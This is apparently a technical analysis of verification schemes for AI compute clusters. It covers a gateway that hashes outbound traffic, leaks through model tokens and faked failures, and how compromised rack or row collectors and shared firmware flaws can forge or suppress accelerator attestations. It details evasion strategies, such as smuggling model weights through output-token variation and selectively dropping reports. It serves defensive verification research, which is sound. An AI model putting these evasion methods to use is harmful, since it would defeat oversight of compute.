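Cankaya and colleagues avoid the chips' security features altogether. They propose to record all data that enters or leaves the data centre, so that an operator can't secretly send out the results of an undeclared job. The recording device, which they call a Secure Gateway Device, would sit on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. It would work like this:

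1. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message. It uses random numbers to which both sides contribute. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the operator can't signal through their timing.
3. A processor hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The operator keeps the original data.
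4. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the computation and checks whether it was the one declared.

The gateway acts as a collector, but neither side has to trust all of it. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without processing it, give each side a copy of what the other side's components send. The operator can confirm that only correct hashes reach the inspector, and the inspector can confirm that the operator's equipment hasn't altered them. A stolen GPU key doesn't help the operator, because the record doesn't depend on any GPU's signature.

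The largest remaining leak is in the output of AI models. Reruns of the same model can differ slightly, so the inspector has to tolerate small deviations, and the operator can use them to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a unit of text the model produces). If 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the leak totals 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU serves customers at full capacity and that the operator controls all the output. A cluster that mostly trains would send out far fewer tokens. Cankaya and colleagues expect that exactly repeatable computation could eliminate most of the leak.

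Faked failures leak much less. At the failure rate that Meta reported for an earlier training run, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. By choosing when to break off a response, the operator could send about 13 bits per failure, or roughly one kilobit a day.

The gateway can't stop a forbidden computation whose result stays inside the cluster or is short enough to get out through such a leak. For example, an operator could train an undeclared model and use it on site. Detecting that would take further measurements, such as tapping the network between the GPUs or comparing total computing time with the declared jobs. The design also needs physical monitoring to rule out an unrecorded cable or a radio link, and it doesn't cover clusters the inspector doesn't know about. Cankaya and colleagues haven't tested it on real hardware yet, but they expect a demonstration to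 cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

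## One compromised collector in an 18,432-accelerator cluster

Suppose a training cluster has 256 racks with 72 accelerators each, or 18,432 accelerators. Each rack has 18 compute trays with four accelerators each, the layout that *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) gives for NVIDIA's GB300 racks. Each rack has a rack collector that gathers reports from its 72 accelerators. The racks stand in 16 rows of 16, and each row has a row collector that gathers the output of its 16 rack collectors and passes the result to the cluster's single verifier.

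The verifier has a complete inventory of the accelerators and sends a fresh nonce in every round. The attacker fully controls one collector, including its keys, but hasn't extracted a key from any accelerator.

### False passes and missing reports

Suppose the attacker controls a rack collector and has altered the firmware of ten accelerators in that rack. Under verdict aggregation, an honest collector would report 62 passes out of 72, but this one reports 72. The row collector is honest, but it can only add that count to those from its other 15 racks, so it reports 1,152 passes out of 1,152. The verifier ends up with 18,432 out of 18,432, as it would for a healthy cluster.

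Under relaying, the collector holds ten signed reports that show altered firmware. It can't edit them, so it can help the attacker only by dropping them. The verifier then finds that ten accelerators in its inventory have no report. Signature aggregation has the same outcome, because the verifier's equation fails unless the collector lists the ten keys as absent. With direct reporting, each server sends its reports straight to the verifier, so the verifier receives all ten and rejects those accelerators.

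An attacker who wants to affect as many accelerators as possible can achieve the following:

| Scheme | False passes, one rack collector | Missing reports, one rack collector | False passes, one row collector | Missing reports, one row collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict aggregation | 72 | 72 | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| Signature aggregation | 0 | 72 | 0 | 1,152 |
| Relaying | 0 | 72 | 0 | 1,152 |
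| Direct reporting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rack is 0.4 per cent of the cluster, and a row is 6.25 per cent.

The zeros for false passes hold only while the accelerators' keys stay secret. But to get 1,152 false passes, an attacker would need 1,152 of those keys under relaying and only one compromised row collector under verdict aggregation.

Verdict aggregation is more secure than the table indicates if the collector's checking code runs in a protected part of the device, as SEDA requires. A software-only attacker can then cause missing reports but no false passes.

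Even if accelerators bypass the rack collector and report directly, a collector with administrator access to the management controllers in its rack could stop 72 accelerators from reporting. A management controller can switch off its tray, and an accelerator without power can't report over any network.

Under signature aggregation, a collector can temporarily do more damage than the table shows. If it multiplies its result by a random value, the verifier can't check any of the 18,432 accelerators. Ambrosin and colleagues promise a result from SANA only if every participant is honest and the network is working. Finding the source takes 32 extra checks, one for each row and one for each rack in the row that failed, and reduces the loss to 72 accelerators.

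### Average damage and chosen damage

Most devices in a tree have nothing below them, so the average damage from one compromised device is much smaller than these figures. The average is easy to calculate. A node's subtree consists of the node itself and everything below it, and its depth is the number of links between it and the root. In any tree with *n* nodes, the mean subtree size is the mean depth plus one:

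(1/*n*) · Σ size(*v*) = (1/*n*) · Σ (depth(*v*) + 1)

To see why, we can list all the devices in each node's subtree. A device at depth 3 appears on four lists, its own and those of the three nodes above it. A device at depth *d* appears on *d* + 1 lists, so the total length of all the lists equals the sum of *d* + 1 over all devices.

A full four-way tree with 5,461 nodes has seven levels:

| Depth | Nodes | Subtree size of each |
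|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 1 | 5,461 |
| 1 | 4 | 1,365 |
| 2 | 16 | 341 |
| 3 | 64 | 85 |
| 4 | 256 | 21 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5 |
| 6 (leaves) | 4,096 | 1 |

The nodes' depths add up to 30,948, so the mean depth is about 5.7 and a node covers about 6.7 devices on average, including itself. Three quarters of the nodes cover only themselves, but a child of the root covers 1,365 devices, which is a quarter of the tree and about 200 times the average.

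The mean subtree size is a fair measure of the damage from malware that infects devices at random. In the 18,432-accelerator cluster, it is only about four nodes, because nearly all the nodes are accelerators. Random malware would hit a row collector less than once in a thousand infections. An attacker who knows the layout will target a node near the top, and has only 16 machines to study if the target is a row collector.

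A fixed layout also makes a compromised collector useful to an attacker for longer. In a swarm, the verifier can start each round from a different device, so the parent that checks a given device can change between rounds. An attacker who has altered device D then has to control whichever neighbour is D's parent in that round, or D will fail the check. In a cluster, the same rack collector checks the same 72 accelerators every time, so compromising it once is enough for every later round.

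### Collectors that share a flaw

SEDA guards against a dishonest parent with double verification, in which the grandparent also checks each device. In this cluster, each row collector would check the 1,152 accelerators in its row as well as its 16 rack collectors, and the verifier would check the rack collectors as well as the row collectors. One compromised collector could then no longer cause false passes. An attacker would have to compromise both a rack's collector and the row collector above it to falsify that rack's results.

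How much protection this gives depends on whether the two collectors fail independently. Suppose each collector has a probability *p* of being compromised in a given year. If the risks are independent, the probability that both are compromised is *p*². Now suppose that a fraction *f* of the risk comes from a flaw that exposes every collector at once. The probability for both becomes approximately

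*f* · *p* + ((1 − *f*) · *p*)²

With an illustrative *p* of 1 per cent, even a small shared risk outweighs the rest:

| Share of the risk from a common flaw | Chance that both collectors are compromised |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% |

If a tenth of the risk is common to the collectors, double verification is about 11 times weaker than it would be if they failed independently. If all of the risk is common, the second check adds nothing. A common flaw can also expose all 272 collectors at once. Under verdict aggregation, an attacker who exploited it could obtain 18,432 false passes, with or without double verification. Under relaying, the same attacker could suppress every report but couldn't forge one.

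Collectors that run the same firmware share its flaws, and attackers do exploit such flaws. On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC SPx, software for management controllers, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities with evidence of active exploitation. The flaw lets an attacker bypass the login. *A Historic First*, a post by Eclypsium, the security company that disclosed the flaw, says that an attacker can do this remotely and that the catalogue had never before included a management-controller flaw.

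According to CISA's entry, reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE, the flaw could affect a component used in different products. Rack and row collectors from two manufacturers could therefore both have the flaw, since the manufacturers may have licensed the same firmware. CISA set a deadline of 16 July 2025 for a fix, about four months after Eclypsium disclosed the flaw. An operator who waited until then would have run every affected collector with a publicly known flaw for that whole time.

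Compromising one controller can also let an attacker take over the next. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. An attacker with administrator access to the ordinary management controller may be able to get the same access to the HGX Management Controller. If these two controllers were parent and grandparent in a tree, the grandparent's check would fail because the parent's had. The entry does not report an actual attack.

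An operator could reduce the common risk by giving row collectors different firmware, administrators and update schedules from rack collectors. Using two kinds of firmware makes it more likely that at least one has a serious flaw at any given time, but less likely that both do, which is a good tradeoff for double verification. The verifier would still have to judge how independent the two are, which is hard when suppliers don't publish what their firmware contains.

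### Eighteen absent accelerators

Reports also go missing without an attacker. If each accelerator is reachable 99.9 per cent of the time, about 18 of the 18,432 are absent in an average round. If absences are independent, the chance that none is absent is

0.999^18,432 ≈ 0.00000001

or one in 100 million. An all-or-nothing test, such as SEDA's rule that every device must pass, would therefore reject practically every round. With a round every five minutes, it would accept the cluster about once in a thousand years. For a healthy cluster to pass half the time, each accelerator would have to be reachable 99.996 per cent of the time, which allows about 20 minutes of absence a year.

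Accelerators don't always fail one at a time, however. Those in a tray depend on the same host processors, and those in a rack may depend on the same network switch. If absences come in larger units, the average number of absent accelerators stays at 18, but more rounds have none:

| What fails as a unit | Number of units | Chance that nothing is absent |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 18,432 | 1 in 100 million |
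| A tray of four | 4,608 | 1% |
| A rack of 72 | 256 | 77% |

Real clusters have a mixture of these failures. The middle row is probably the closest to a real cluster, since repairs usually take a whole server out of use. Even in that row, an all-or-nothing test would fail 99 times out of 100.

The assumption of 99.9 per cent availability is generous by published standards. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines two and a half years of errors on Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. The average GPU node was available 99.5 per cent of the time, which would leave 92 accelerators absent in the example. Cui and colleagues treat 99.9 per cent as an improvement still to be made. Google also regards this level as demanding. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), the servers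 that host its accelerators would need more than 99.9 per cent availability without optical switches that route around failures.

New types of hardware have lower availability. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) covers a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators that were early in their commercial life. Monthly availability rose from 86 per cent in March 2025 to 99 per cent in June, then slipped to 98 per cent in July. In the example cluster, these rates would leave about 2,500, 190 and 400 accelerators absent.

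These figures all measure whether hardware is available for work, but a machine that can't train may still be able to answer a verifier. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failures over 55 days in a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. In two, the machine was unreachable, and in another two, a GPU had lost the connection to its server. The rest were mostly link errors, memory errors and slow performance, which wouldn't necessarily prevent attestation.

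The number of absent accelerators also depends on how long each absence lasts. On average,

absent accelerators = failures per hour × accelerators lost per failure × hours until they return

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes when Meta trains on 100,000 GPUs. At the same rate per accelerator, a cluster of 18,432 would have a failure roughly every hour and 40 minutes. If each failure removed a tray of four accelerators, the trays would have to return after seven and a half hours on average to keep the number of absent accelerators down to 18.

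Seven and a half hours is plausible but not certain. On Delta, a fault in a GPU's control processor once took a node out of service for 23 hours. At Microsoft, the average time to detect a faulty node and revalidate it fell from 56 hours in March 2025 to 5 hours in July, not counting any wait for replacement hardware.

### Telling faults from attacks

If absences are independent and average 18 per round, a verifier that tolerates up to 30 would accept more than 99 per cent of healthy rounds. But in an average round, an attacker could silence another 12 accelerators without exceeding the limit, and the count alone can't distinguish these from ordinary faults. The verifier can collect more evidence by repeating the request, trying another route and keeping a record of which accelerators were absent.

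Retries help with short interruptions. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which 22.7 per cent of failures went away after a restart on the same hardware. Those machines would probably have answered a second attestation request a few minutes later, but many others would not. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. In Lablup's cluster, software restarted failed training jobs about every 11 minutes, but only four of 12 series of restarts succeeded, after an average of six attempts per series.

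Each retry needs a new nonce, and the verifier should keep a record of the first failure. Without that record, an attacker could stop an altered accelerator from responding, restore the approved firmware and let the accelerator pass on the second attempt. Under relaying and direct reporting, the verifier can query only the 18 missing accelerators again. SEDA's totals don't identify those accelerators, so the verifier would have to repeat the whole round.

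If a rack collector sends nothing, the verifier can contact the rack's 18 trays over the front-end network instead. If all 72 accelerators respond, the fault or attack is at the collector or on its connection. This alternative path has to carry the accelerators' own signed reports, because a second route for the collector's totals would deliver the same false count.

The two paths should share as little equipment as possible, though separate cables don't help during a power cut. In Lablup's cluster, training, storage and management traffic use physically separate networks. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes how Alibaba connects servers to two switches in each rack, so that the loss of one doesn't disconnect them.

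Alibaba's failure rates also indicate which missing reports are suspicious. Each month, 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and rack switches fail, and 0.051 per cent of the switches crash or have a critical error. With one link per accelerator and one switch per rack, the example cluster would lose about ten links a month and one switch every eight months. A single missing accelerator is therefore routine, but a whole rack that stops reporting is worth investigating every time, unless the operator had announced maintenance or the power failed. A careful attacker would therefore suppress one or two reports instead of all 72 in a rack.

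To detect an attacker who hides one altered accelerator by dropping its report, the verifier needs the names of the absent accelerators. The attacker has to drop the report in every round, so the same name keeps appearing. Ordinary faults can produce the same pattern. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. An attacker might choose a server with a history of faults, so the verifier should compare repeated absences with repair records and, if necessary, have someone inspect the machine.

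Faults with a common cause can look like an attack too. Salpekar and colleagues found that a growing number of the storage failures in Meta's cluster came from a single firmware bug that made drives refuse to write data. If many accelerators with the same firmware version disappear together, the verifier can't conclude from that alone that an attacker is responsible.

Repairs can also change which keys the verifier should expect. When a host fails in Microsoft's cluster, its virtual machine moves to a healthy host. The same machine name may then refer to different hardware, whose attestation reports will fail verification until someone updates the inventory.

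Some swarm protocols remove absent devices from the network instead. In EAPA, as Ahmadi and colleagues describe it, the verifier accepts healthy devices' reports of absences and deletes the suspicious devices they name. This would be risky in a cluster, because a rack collector with stolen keys could pass as healthy and declare all 72 of its accelerators absent. If the verifier deleted them, later rounds would count as complete without checking that rack. It is safer to keep every accelerator on the inventory, mark the absent ones as unchecked and give them no work until they report.

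### What each scheme assumes about interior nodes

The table below lists seven assumptions that a scheme might make about its interior nodes. "Yes" means a false pass becomes possible if the assumption fails. "One of two" means either the parent or the grandparent has to satisfy the assumption.

Implementations differ most in how they ensure that reports are fresh. In SEDA, each parent generates the nonces for its children, so the verifier relies on the parent to choose new ones. SANA's devices sign the verifier's own nonce. Relaying is just as safe if the verifier supplies the nonce, but one of the paths NVIDIA documents for GB200 switch trays doesn't require this.

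Delivery means an interior node passes on requests and reports promptly. If the verifier sets a deadline, a delivery failure leads only to missing reports. Direct reporting has no interior nodes, but it still relies on the host processor and the network to deliver reports.

| Assumption | Verdict aggregation | Verdict aggregation with double verification | Signature aggregation | Relaying | Direct reporting |
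|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict: the node compares measurements correctly | Yes | One of two | No | No | No |
| Honest count: the node adds up results correctly | Yes | One of two | No | No | No |
| Secret keys: nobody has extracted the node's keys | Yes | One of two | No | No | No |
| Protected code: malware can't change the node's checking program | Yes | One of two | No | No | No |
| Fresh nonce: the node doesn't reuse an old one | Yes | One of two | No | Only if the node chooses the nonce | No |
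| Delivery: the node passes on requests and reports | Only for a complete result | Only for a complete result | Only for a complete result | Only for a complete result | No |
| Independent failure: one flaw doesn't expose several nodes | Only to limit the number of false passes | Yes | Only to limit the number of missing reports | Only to limit the number of missing reports | No |
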